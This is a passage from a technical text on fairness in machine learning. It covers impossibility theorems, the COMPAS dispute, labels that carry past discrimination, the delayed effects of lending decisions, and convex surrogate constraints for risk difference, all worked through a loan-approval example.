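Calibration does not prevent redlining either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If the two groups repay equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse reliable borrowers who live in neighbourhoods where default is common.

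### Chouldechova's identity

Base rates limit which of these rates can be equal at once. Let p be a group's base rate and n its size, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for its true positive rate, false positive rate and precision. The group contains np people who would repay, and the lender approves np × TPR of them. For every approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters. Multiplying the two gives the number of approved defaulters, and dividing by the n(1 − p) defaulters in the group gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

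FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

It holds for both groups in the loan example:

- Protected group: (0.40/0.60) × (16/104) × 0.65 = 0.067
- Unprotected group: (0.60/0.40) × (66/234) × 0.65 = 0.275

The first factor is the odds of repayment, 0.67 for the protected group and 1.5 for the unprotected group. If both groups had the same precision and true positive rate, the unprotected group's false positive rate would have to be 2.25 times the protected group's. A lender that approves any defaulters therefore cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds while the base rates differ.

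Equalised odds conflicts with demographic parity too. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

risk difference = (0.60 − 0.40) × (TPR − FPR)

If two groups have the same error rates but different repayment rates, the risk difference is zero only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which means the classifier's predictions don't distinguish repayers from defaulters. With a true positive rate of 65%, a false positive rate of 20% and repayment rates 20 percentage points apart, the risk difference would be 0.09. A more accurate classifier would have a larger risk difference, up to 0.20. Grazioso and colleagues report that equal decisions and equal errors can both be achieved under very specific conditions when there are more than two possible decisions.

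The best-known dispute over such metrics concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a US defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. The positive prediction here is that the defendant will reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas in lending a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

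Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. At these base rates, a classifier with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Differences in criminal history did not explain the whole disparity. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

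Chouldechova also calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision at the white defendants' level of 59% would require the tool to miss about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. If precision were allowed to differ, the false positive and false negative rates could each be equal across the two groups, and Chouldechova suggests that this may be the better choice in some cases.

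### What Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved

Kleinberg and colleagues reached a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. The result applies to any method of scoring, including human judgement.

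Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, the share of its members who repay. If repayers average a and defaulters average b, then p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to b = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − a). For the loan applicants, b must equal 0.67 × (1 − a) in one group and 1.5 × (1 − a) in the other. If a and b are the same in both groups, then a must be 1 and b must be 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

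Allowing small violations does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues' second theorem shows that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. For the loan applicants, the same equation implies that if the scores are exactly calibrated and each pair of averages may differ by up to 0.05, the protected group's repayers must still have an average score of at least 0.85. Allowing a gap of up to 0.10 lowers this minimum to 0.70.

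Limits on decisions can leave more room. Suppose the lender accepts differences of up to 0.10 on every metric and changes some of its decisions to produce these rates:

| Rate | Protected group | Unprotected group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 136/400 = 34% | 264/600 = 44% | 0.10 |
| True positive rate | 112/160 = 70% | 216/360 = 60% | 0.10 |
| False positive rate | 24/240 = 10% | 48/240 = 20% | 0.10 |
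| Precision | 112/136 = 82.4% | 216/264 = 81.8% | 0.01 |

The new decisions meet all four limits, and 736 of them are correct, the same number as before. Whether a real lender could do this depends on how well its scores separate borrowers who repay from those who default.

In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) show that a classifier can sometimes satisfy approximate versions of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together on real data. They did this by adjusting trained classifiers for COMPAS and for the income task in Folktables. The adjustment changed few predictions, and the loss of accuracy was close to the smallest possible. However, the method uses each person's group to make a decision, so it fails Žliobaitė's twin test, and the constraints can become impossible to meet when there are few data.

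Meeting every limit doesn't make a classifier useful. A lender that approved only eight protected applicants and 18 others, all certain to repay, would have equal error rates, perfect precision and a risk difference of 0.01, but it would refuse 95% of the people who would repay.

### Objections to constraining the risk difference

Since the criteria conflict, some researchers argue for dropping demographic parity. One objection is that it forbids a perfect classifier. If the lender approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, it would approve 40% of the protected group and 60% of the others. The risk difference would be 0.20, the same as now, and removing the difference would require at least 80 wrong decisions. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory, because it represents the actual outcome. Such a predictor always satisfies equalised odds, which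 they count as an advantage of that criterion.

This objection assumes that the label is accurate and that a group's lower base rate is no reason to give it more loans. Defenders of demographic parity dispute one or both assumptions.

A separate objection is that a lender can meet the constraint by approving the wrong people. If the lender closed the gap by approving 80 protected applicants who would default, the default rate among the group's approved borrowers would rise from 13% to 48%, compared with 22% for everyone else. The lender could then cite these defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues call this tactic a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also describe an innocent version, in which an organisation that doesn't understand a group's culture looks for talent in the wrong places. Hardt and colleagues note that the problem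 can arise naturally when one group has little training data.

The objection shows that demographic parity is not sufficient, but not that it is a bad constraint. Minimising prediction error under the constraint favours approving the protected applicants most likely to repay, provided the learner can identify them. Equal opportunity has a similar weakness. If the lender approved 65% of protected applicants by lottery, their true positive rate would still be 65%, but so would their false positive rate. Equalised odds would rule this out, because the other group's false positive rate is 27.5%.

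### The argument that parity harms the protected group

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a broader argument that applies to equal error rates as well as equal decisions. Suppose a repaid loan brings a benefit g and a default costs l. Lending then does more good than harm whenever the chance of repayment exceeds l/(g + l). If g and l are the same for everyone, the best policy is to estimate each applicant's chance of repayment as accurately as possible and apply this cut-off to all.

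Using the same risk cut-off for everyone will usually produce unequal selection rates and error rates, because the groups have different distributions of risk. The most efficient way to equalise the rates is to use a different cut-off for each group, but at least one of those cut-offs will be wrong for the group it applies to.

They illustrate this with the Broward County defendants. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the right cut-off is a 25% risk. Equal detention rates would require a cut-off of 16% for white defendants and 31% for black ones. (The paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own explanation.) Courts would then detain some white defendants whose risk did not justify it and release some higher-risk black defendants. If most victims belonged to the offender's own community, crimes by those released would mostly harm black communities.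 Equalising false positive rates would require almost the same cut-offs, 17% and 31%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel add that error rates are poor evidence of unequal treatment, because they depend on everyone above or below the cut-off, not just those close to it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the loan example, approved protected applicants repay more often than other approved applicants (87% against 78%), which suggests that the lender sets a higher standard for the protected group. But only 20% of refused protected applicants would have repaid, compared with 42% of other refused applicants, which suggests the opposite. Both patterns can occur under a single cut-off if the lender can tell good risks from bad more easily in the protected group.

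A group's error rate can also fall without its members being treated more fairly. If police began to arrest more black people for minor drug offences, and courts released them as low risk, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall because more people would count as correctly released. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds encourages a decision maker to collect better data on the group with more errors. But Corbett-Davies and Goel found that their predictions were already slightly better for black defendants than for white ones, with an AUC (the chance that a person who reoffends has a higher score than one who does not) of 0.76 against 0.75. They could equalise the false positive rates by ignoring information about black defendants until the AUC for that group fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

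The argument for a single cut-off is persuasive when its assumptions hold. But a bank's most profitable cut-off may not be the best for society, and the consequences of a wrong decision may differ between people. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that lenders might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. They also call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

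### When the labels carry past discrimination

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity all treat the recorded label as correct. If the label reflects past discrimination, a classifier can satisfy these metrics by reproducing that discrimination, which critics call bias preservation.

Suppose the loan files record only whether an officer judged each applicant to be a good risk, not whether the applicant repaid. Of the 400 protected applicants, 240 would repay, but officers marked 80 of them as bad risks out of prejudice, which leaves the 160 positive labels in the example. The true base rate is 60% in both groups. According to the files, the classifier has a true positive rate of 65% in both groups, so equal opportunity appears to hold. But it approves only 120 protected applicants, so it approves at most half of the 240 who would repay, and the true gap is at least 15 percentage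 points.

A classifier that reproduced the officers' labels perfectly would satisfy all the error-based criteria and refuse all 80 of these people. A limit on the risk difference would expose the problem, since a perfect predictor of actual repayment would approve 60% of both groups. This is the strongest reason to prefer demographic parity. The objection about perfect prediction doesn't apply here, because the officers' labels don't represent actual repayment.

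The defence depends on how much of the difference in base rates is due to bad labels. If officers had misjudged only 40 protected applicants, the true base rate would be 50%. A perfect classifier would then still have a risk difference of 0.10, so requiring zero would overcorrect.

A better label may also be available. In lending, Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that failure to pay is exactly the event a lender wants to predict. In criminal justice, they cite evidence that arrests reflect the racial mix of offenders fairly well for violent crime but not for drug offences. But Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, and warns that comparisons of error rates may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often.

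A lender observes repayment only for the people it approves. From its files, it can calculate precision for the two groups as 104/120 and 234/300. The true positive rate also depends on how many refused applicants would have repaid, and nobody knows those numbers, which are 56 and 126 here. The lender could estimate them by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It could also use the randomness in human decisions, for example by studying people whom a lenient officer approved but a stricter one would have refused.

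### When the base rates are accurate but unjust

Some people also defend demographic parity while accepting the labels as accurate. A group may repay less often because employers underpay its members or because earlier lenders kept them from building up savings. A classifier that predicts repayment perfectly will then carry that disadvantage into lending decisions. Equalised odds would not prevent this, because it allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates do.

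*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) traces many disagreements over metrics to unstated and often incompatible assumptions about society. One such disagreement is whether a lender should make up for unequal pay, and no calculation on the loan table can settle it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination helped create the differences in reoffending rates. But they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring those differences accurately, and they would leave it to policymakers to reduce them. This approach keeps the predictions accurate, but it helps the protected group only if someone acts on the cause of the differences.

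The argument for equal decisions is stronger when approval benefits people regardless of their predicted outcome. A job interview does little harm to an unsuccessful candidate, whereas a loan can leave a borrower worse off. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Grazioso and colleagues note that doctors would not want to diagnose men and women at equal rates if a disease is more common in one sex.

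Requiring equal decisions can change the base rates. In a model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen (2018), employers apply demographic parity in a temporary labour market. This encourages members of an under-represented group to invest in education and training, and the permanent labour market eventually reaches an equitable state in which the constraint is no longer needed.

### Effects on later credit scores

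Whether more approvals help a group depends on what happens to the people approved. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this for lending. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, so the expected change for someone with score x is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where ρ(x) is the chance of repayment, c₊ the gain and c₋ the (negative) change after default. In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

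Banks are usually more cautious than this. If a default costs a bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. People with a 67% to 80% chance would benefit on average from loans the bank doesn't want to make. A fairness constraint that increases lending to the protected group can help these people, but if it increases lending too much, it will also reach people whose scores are likely to fall.

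The same figures show the risk in the loan example. The protected group's 104 repayments and 16 defaults raise its average score by (104 × 75 − 16 × 150)/400 = 13.5 points. Suppose the lender approves 80 more of its members to equalise selection rates. The group gains from these extra loans only if at least 54 of the 80 repay, but just 56 of all 280 refused applicants would. If the lender chose the 80 at random, about 16 would repay, and the net effect of all 200 loans would be to lower the group's average score by 7.5 points.

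Liu and colleagues use "active harm" to mean a fall in the average score, and "relative harm" to mean a smaller rise than the unconstrained bank would produce. They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each cause improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the groups' scores and sizes. In their model, the unconstrained bank never causes active harm as long as it is more cautious than borrowers' own interests require.

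Neither constraint is always better for the protected group. Under demographic parity, a bank tends to lend too much to the protected group when that group is small, because the bank's profit depends mostly on the majority and the shared selection rate stays close to the majority's. Under equal opportunity, the bank can lend the protected group too little. If the group has a lower selection rate but already a higher true positive rate than the majority, equalising the true positive rates gives it fewer loans than before.

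The simulation used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as lending without a constraint did. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and neither constraint lowered it.

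These results depend on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a refused applicant's score stays the same on average, although their model can include harm from refusal. Under this assumption, a person who loses a job because they could not get a loan to repair a car would count as unaffected. The model also covers only one round of lending. The results favour fairness constraints more when the bank underestimates the protected group's ability to repay, since the unconstrained bank then lends the group too little.

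If a lender can predict the effects of its loans, it can aim for good ones directly. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the protected group's average improvement while limiting the bank's loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead makes delayed impact a constraint on training. Each constraint is a function g(θ) of the model's parameters θ, and the model satisfies it if g(θ) ≤ 0. The method can also include ordinary fairness constraints, although the paper leaves testing such combinations to future work.

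The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the usual procedure as learning a classifier from past data, estimating its delayed impact from the outcomes that follow, and using that estimate to improve later decisions. It also notes that the pool of loan applicants changes with the economy, so a lender has to maintain fairness continuously.

### Labels, base rates and the choice of constraint

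*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) found that equal opportunity, demographic parity and equalised odds were the most common measures in recent papers. It offers a flowchart based on twelve criteria for choosing a measure. The choice depends largely on how the labels were produced, why the base rates differ and how a mistaken approval affects the person who receives it.

| What the facts show | Suitable constraint |
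|---|---|
| Labels are past human judgements that may be prejudiced, and no better label exists | Risk difference |
| Labels are reliable, and wrongful refusal is the main harm | Difference in true positive rates |
| Labels are reliable, and wrongful approvals matter as well | Differences in true and false positive rates |
| Labels are reliable, base rates differ because of injustice, and approval rarely harms anyone | Risk difference |
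| Labels are reliable, base rates differ because of injustice, but approval can harm people | Delayed impact, if the lender can predict it |

If the true base rates are equal, the choice matters much less, because a classifier can satisfy all the criteria at once. An analyst should therefore check whether the recorded difference in base rates is real before giving up any criterion. It can help to compare the labels with an independent source, as criminologists did with arrests and victims' reports.

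For the lender in the example, repayment is a better label than an officer's opinion, and a default hurts the borrower. Equal opportunity is therefore a reasonable constraint if the lender can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid. An employer choosing whom to interview has much better reason than the lender to limit the risk difference if its only labels are the past decisions of managers who may have been prejudiced.

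## Turning a metric into a constraint a learner can use

Suppose an employer wants to train a classifier f whose risk difference, RD(f), stays within 0.05. Standard optimisation methods can't handle the constraint |RD(f)| ≤ 0.05 because RD(f) is calculated from yes-or-no decisions. Most researchers replace it with a surrogate, a smoother function of the classifier's scores. The learner then limits the surrogate, but the true risk difference can be much larger.

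### Why a count is hard to optimise

A typical classifier computes a score h(x) from an applicant's features and approves the applicant if the score is above zero. Gradient methods train it in small steps. At each step, they calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then move the weights in the direction that reduces it.

The risk difference gives a learner no direction for adjusting the weights. Changing them slightly may alter all 1,000 scores in the loan table, but if no score crosses zero, the gap stays at 0.20. When one more protected applicant's score crosses zero, the gap drops at once by 1/400 (0.0025). Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, list this flatness as one of two obstacles.

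The other problem is that the constraint isn't convex. A constraint is convex if, whenever two settings of the weights satisfy it, every setting between them does too. With a convex loss and convex constraints, a learner that can't improve its solution by small steps has found the best one. A limit on the risk difference fails this condition even in a simple case. Suppose the lender adds a constant b to every score. A large positive b approves everyone and a large negative b approves nobody, so the gap is zero in both cases. The lender's current classifier lies between these extremes and has a gap of 0.20.

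Counting wrong predictions causes the same problem, which learners have long avoided by minimising a convex surrogate such as the logistic loss. A limit on the risk difference is harder to replace because it has two sides, RD ≤ τ and −RD ≤ τ. If a convex function R replaces the risk difference, R ≤ τ is a convex constraint, but −R ≤ τ usually isn't. For example, with one weight w, R = w² − 1 and τ = 0.05, the constraint R ≤ τ restricts w to a single interval around zero. Adding −R ≤ τ removes the middle of that interval and leaves two separate pieces.

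Only a linear function avoids this, because no other convex function stays convex when its sign changes. A developer who wants a convex problem can use a linear surrogate for both limits, drop one of the limits, or use a different surrogate for each. Researchers have tried all three.

### Limits on average scores

Zafar and his co-authors chose a linear surrogate, the covariance between group membership and the signed distance d(x) from the decision boundary:

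−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Here z is 1 for the unprotected group and 0 for the protected group, z̄ is the average of z, and d is positive for people the classifier approves. In a linear classifier, d is a weighted sum of the features, so both limits are convex. The learner needs z only during training.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) shows that the covariance equals N₀N₁/N² times the difference between the two groups' average distances, where N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes and N is their sum. For the loan table this factor is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the average distance were 0.3 for the unprotected group and −0.2 for the protected group, the covariance would be 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12.

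The method can nearly eliminate the gap in selection rates between groups. Zafar and colleagues generated data for 4,000 artificial people. An ordinary logistic regression selected 74% of one group and 33% of the other. As they tightened c, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.18 and then to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 87% to 74%. In a second dataset, where group and label were more closely related, the gap fell from 0.66 to 0.01.

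Replacing d with min(0, y·d), where the label y is 1 or −1, extends the idea to error rates. The new function is zero for everyone the classifier gets right, so only mistakes contribute to the covariance. Restricting the sum to people with negative labels targets the false positive rate. Because the function has a bend, the constraint is no longer convex, and the usual solvers can't guarantee the best solution.

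Michele Donini and colleagues proposed a similar linear constraint in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints* (2018). It limits the difference between the groups' average scores directly:

|(1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ/pᵢ) h(xᵢ)| ≤ τ

where s is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and pᵢ is the share of people in person i's group. They designed it for equal opportunity, so they averaged only over people with positive labels. Applied to everyone, it is Zafar's constraint without the factor N₀N₁/N².

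Donini's group also gave a condition under which the true gap exceeds the surrogate by at most Δ. Roughly, each group's average score must be close to its average decision, with decisions coded as 1 or −1. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, object that this condition isn't convex either, so a developer can check it only after training, when the true gap is just as easy to compute.

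*Satisfying Real-World Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh et al., 2016) drops one of the two limits on risk difference. According to *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019), Goh et al.'s convex constraint works in only one direction and can't prevent reverse bias. With only the limit RD ≤ 0.05, a lender could approve 60% of the protected group and 40% of everyone else, a risk difference of −0.20. A learner is unlikely to go that far when the labels favour the unprotected group, because it would lose accuracy. But a loose surrogate may still push the risk difference below zero.

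### When the surrogate and the true gap disagree

Equal average scores don't imply equal selection rates, as Han and colleagues' example of two groups averaging 0.5 shows. *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) illustrates two small datasets in which a linear surrogate fails in opposite ways. In the first, the surrogate is 0 but the true risk difference is 0.25. In the second, the risk difference is 0 but the surrogate is 0.5. Datasets with four invented people per group can reproduce both results.

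| | Unprotected scores | Protected scores | Gap in average score | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint met, decisions unequal | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Constraint violated, decisions equal | 2, 2, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, one protected applicant with a very high score offsets three refusals. The bottom row is a counterexample to a claim by Zafar and colleagues. They call the covariance a proxy because a value of zero doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, but they say that equal selection rates do make it approximately zero. That is true if the whole distribution of distances is the same in both groups, but it can fail if only the shares above zero match. A tight limit on the covariance may therefore rule out classifiers that satisfy demographic parity.

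Lohaus and colleagues point out that a linear surrogate has another weakness. It ignores the cut-off, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the difference between the averages unchanged. For the lender in the top row, the surrogate stays at zero whatever constant the lender adds to all eight scores. But adding 1.5 leads it to approve everyone, which gives a risk difference of zero, while subtracting 2 leads it to approve only one applicant, who is protected, which gives a risk difference of −0.25.

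The limit c is also hard to choose, because no formula converts a risk-difference tolerance of 0.05 into a value of c. Zafar's group started from the value for an unconstrained classifier and multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1. A developer who needs a particular risk difference has to try several factors, retraining and measuring the gap each time.

### Rewriting the risk difference as an average

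Wu and colleagues wanted a convex problem whose solution would provably respect the true limit. They began by rewriting the risk difference as an average over all applicants. Let η(x) be the probability that someone with features x belongs to the unprotected group, and p the unprotected group's share of all applicants. Then

RD(h) = E[ (η(x)/p)·1{h(x) > 0} + ((1 − η(x))/(1 − p))·1{h(x) < 0} − 1 ]

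where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula follows from replacing the protected group's approval rate with 1 minus its refusal rate, then applying Bayes' rule.

The income bands used earlier for the loan table show how it works. Of 500 high earners, 400 are in the unprotected group, so η = 0.8. Of 500 low earners, 200 are, so η = 0.4. The overall share p is 0.6. Each decision then adds a fixed amount to the average:

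| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.8/0.6 − 1 = +0.33 | 0.2/0.4 − 1 = −0.50 |
| Low income | 0.4/0.6 − 1 = −0.33 | 0.6/0.4 − 1 = +0.50 |

If the lender approves 66% of high earners and 18% of low earners in both groups, the average is 0.05 among high earners and 0.35 among low earners. Half the applicants are in each band, so the risk difference is 0.20, as before.

### Testing whether a constraint is necessary

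The same formula gives the largest risk difference that any rule based on the features could produce. The rule that produces it makes whichever decision adds more to the average for each kind of applicant. It approves people with η(x) ≥ p, who are at least as likely as the average applicant to belong to the unprotected group, and refuses everyone else. Wu and colleagues call this maximum RD⁺. Reversing every decision gives the minimum, RD⁻, which equals −RD⁺.

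If RD⁺ is no larger than the tolerance, every classifier that uses only these features satisfies the constraint, so the developer can train without it. For the loan applicants, the most unequal rule based on income approves all high earners and refuses all low earners. It approves 67% of the unprotected group and 25% of the protected group, so RD⁺ is 0.42 and a constraint may be necessary.

Zhang and colleagues give an example that passes the test, in which a college admits students by their grades alone. Of 100 men, 51 have high grades, and of 100 women, 48 do. The college has only four possible fixed rules:

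- Admit everyone, with a gap of 0.
- Admit those with high grades, with a gap of 0.51 − 0.48 = 0.03 (the paper prints 0.02).
- Admit those with low grades, with a gap of −0.03.
- Admit nobody, with a gap of 0.

With a tolerance of 0.05, no constraint is necessary, whatever the learner does.

Wu and colleagues ran the test on the Adult and Dutch datasets and on a version of Adult in which they reduced every attribute to two values and shuffled the sex column. They also trained four ordinary classifiers on each dataset. The table shows the largest possible risk difference and the range the four classifiers produced on test data.

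| Dataset | Maximum (RD⁺) | Four ordinary classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.967 | 0.316 to 0.447 |
| Dutch census | 0.516 | 0.144 to 0.185 |
| Adult, sex shuffled | 0.046 | 0.000 to 0.001 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, only the shuffled data pass. The test is strict because it is based on the most discriminatory rule possible, and learners that aim for accuracy produce much smaller gaps. On the Dutch data, the classifiers' gaps were about a third of the maximum or less. Detailed features also make the test harder to pass. If a combination of features occurs only once in the data, the observed share η is 0 or 1, and many such combinations push RD⁺ towards 1. The test is therefore most useful for classifiers with a few coarse inputs. It also applies only to the developer's data, and the gap among new applicants may be larger because of sampling error.

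### A separate surrogate for each limit

When the test fails, Wu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no conditions in their formula with a convex function κ for the upper limit and a concave function δ for the lower one. Writing RD_κ and RD_δ for the results, the constraints are

RD_κ(h) ≤ c₁ and −RD_δ(h) ≤ c₂

Both are convex, because changing the sign of a concave function makes it convex. The paper lists three pairs, where α is a score:

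| Name | κ(α) | δ(α) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(α + 1, 0) | min(α, 1) |
| Square | (α + 1)² | 1 − (1 − α)² |
| Exponential | exp(α) | 1 − exp(−α) |

The thresholds c₁ and c₂ can't simply equal τ. With the hinge pair, a classifier that scores everyone zero has an RD_κ of 1, so requiring RD_κ ≤ 0.05 would force the protected group's average score to be at least 0.95 above the other group's, which risks reverse bias.

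To find suitable thresholds, Wu and colleagues adapted a known result about surrogate losses. It bounds how far the true quantity is above its minimum by how far the surrogate is above its own. If κ is convex and δ concave, and both slope upwards at zero, then every classifier satisfies

- ψ_κ(RD(h) − RD⁻) ≤ RD_κ(h) − RD_κ⁻
- ψ_δ(RD⁺ − RD(h)) ≤ RD_δ⁺ − RD_δ(h)

RD_κ⁻ is the smallest value the convex surrogate can take on the data, and RD_δ⁺ is the largest value the concave one can take. The function ψ depends on the surrogate and measures how much the surrogate must move from its best value when a score is on the wrong side of zero. For the hinge pair, ψ(μ) = μ.

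Inverting these inequalities gives an upper and a lower bound on the true risk difference. Requiring the bounds to lie between −τ and τ gives the refined constraints:

- RD_κ(h) ≤ ψ_κ(τ − RD⁻) + RD_κ⁻
- −RD_δ(h) ≤ ψ_δ(τ + RD⁺) − RD_δ⁺

The preprint and the published paper both print the second line with signs that don't follow from the bound. The right-hand sides are constants that the developer can calculate before training. Any classifier that meets both constraints has a true risk difference within τ on the data, which the linear constraints could not guarantee.

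### Why the guarantee rarely applies

There may be no classifier that meets both constraints. Lohaus and colleagues tried the hinge pair on a small artificial dataset and found none at any tolerance up to 1.13, even though a risk difference can't exceed 1. They print the second threshold with the preprint's sign, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the corrected bounds lead to the same conclusion.

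For the hinge pair, κ(α) is at least 1 greater than δ(α) at every score, so RD_κ is at least 2 greater than RD_δ for every classifier. The two constraints can hold together only if c₁ + c₂ ≥ 2. The refined thresholds for this pair are both 1 + τ − RD⁺, so their sum reaches 2 only if τ ≥ RD⁺. At that tolerance, the data already pass the test for needing no constraint. For the loan applicants, with RD⁺ = 0.42 and τ = 0.05, each threshold would be 0.63 and their sum 1.27, below the required 2.

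Wu and colleagues did not encounter this in their experiments because they adjusted c₁ and c₂ by hand. They compared the hinge pair with both of Zafar's constraints, the covariance and the bent version, on Adult and the Dutch census. The hinge pair reached much smaller risk differences than either, and had a lower loss than the bent version at the same risk difference. These results are good evidence for using two surrogates, but they don't test the guarantee.

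The calculation above also suggests why the hinge pair did better than the covariance. When c₁ = c₂ = 1, the tightest equal setting that any classifier can meet, the pair combines a linear constraint, that the groups have the same average score, with a cap that keeps every score between −1 and 1. The cap rules out the score of 3 that hid three refusals in the earlier example.

### Ratios and error rates

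The framework extends to other metrics by changing the weights in the average. What Wu and colleagues call the risk ratio is the unprotected group's selection rate divided by the protected group's, which is the reciprocal of the impact ratio. A ratio is awkward to optimise, but multiplying by the denominator turns the limit into a weighted difference:

E[ (η(x)/p)·1{h(x) > 0} + τ·((1 − η(x))/(1 − p))·1{h(x) < 0} ] − τ ≤ 0

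(In both versions of the paper, the second condition also has h(x) > 0, which would not give the ratio.) In the loan table, the ratio is 0.50/0.30 = 1.67. With a limit of 1.25, equivalent to an impact ratio of 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.50 − 1.25 × 0.30 = 0.125, so the lender violates the constraint. A second constraint with the groups swapped would limit the ratio in the other direction.

Equalised odds applies the original formula separately to each true label y. P(unprotected | x, y) replaces η(x), and P(unprotected | y) replaces p. Among the 520 loan applicants who would repay, 360 are unprotected, so p becomes 0.69. Among the 480 who would default, p becomes 0.50. With an upper and a lower limit for each label, the learner has four constraints. Equal opportunity needs only the two for applicants who would repay.

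### What Lohaus and colleagues found in 2020

By 2020 linear constraints were in wide use, and Lohaus and colleagues tested how well the constraints controlled the true gap. They used six datasets: Adult, the Dutch census, German credit, COMPAS, Communities and Crime (records of US communities) and CelebA (descriptions of celebrity photographs, used to predict who is smiling). They removed the protected attribute from the features, set the tolerance to zero and repeated each experiment ten times. They trained linear classifiers and classifiers with a radial basis function, which can draw curved boundaries, and chose the other training settings for accuracy alone.

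The results for the flexible classifiers under Zafar's constraint are absolute values from test data. The surrogate is the gap in average scores.

| Dataset | Risk difference, no constraint | Surrogate, with constraint | Risk difference, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Adult | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dutch census | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
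| Communities and Crime | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| German credit | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

On the Adult dataset, the constraint cut the surrogate from 0.52 to 0.02 but left the risk difference almost unchanged. Donini's version gave similar results. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible classifier can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, which loses little accuracy but changes few decisions.

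The linear classifiers usually did better. Zafar's constraint reduced their risk difference from 0.65 to 0.15 on Communities and Crime, but only from 0.25 to 0.21 on CelebA. On the Dutch data, the risk difference under the constraint was 0.03. On Adult it was zero, but the error rate was 24%, the same as for a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction, and all the methods tended to learn that classifier.

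The results depend heavily on how the developer chooses the training settings. When Lohaus and colleagues instead picked the fairest settings among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the linear constraints matched the best methods on most datasets, though they still failed on CelebA with a linear classifier. Lohaus and colleagues regard the improvement as a weak defence of the constraints, because the search over settings, rather than the constraint, may have made the classifiers fair. Still, a developer who measures the true gap while tuning can avoid many of the failures in the table.

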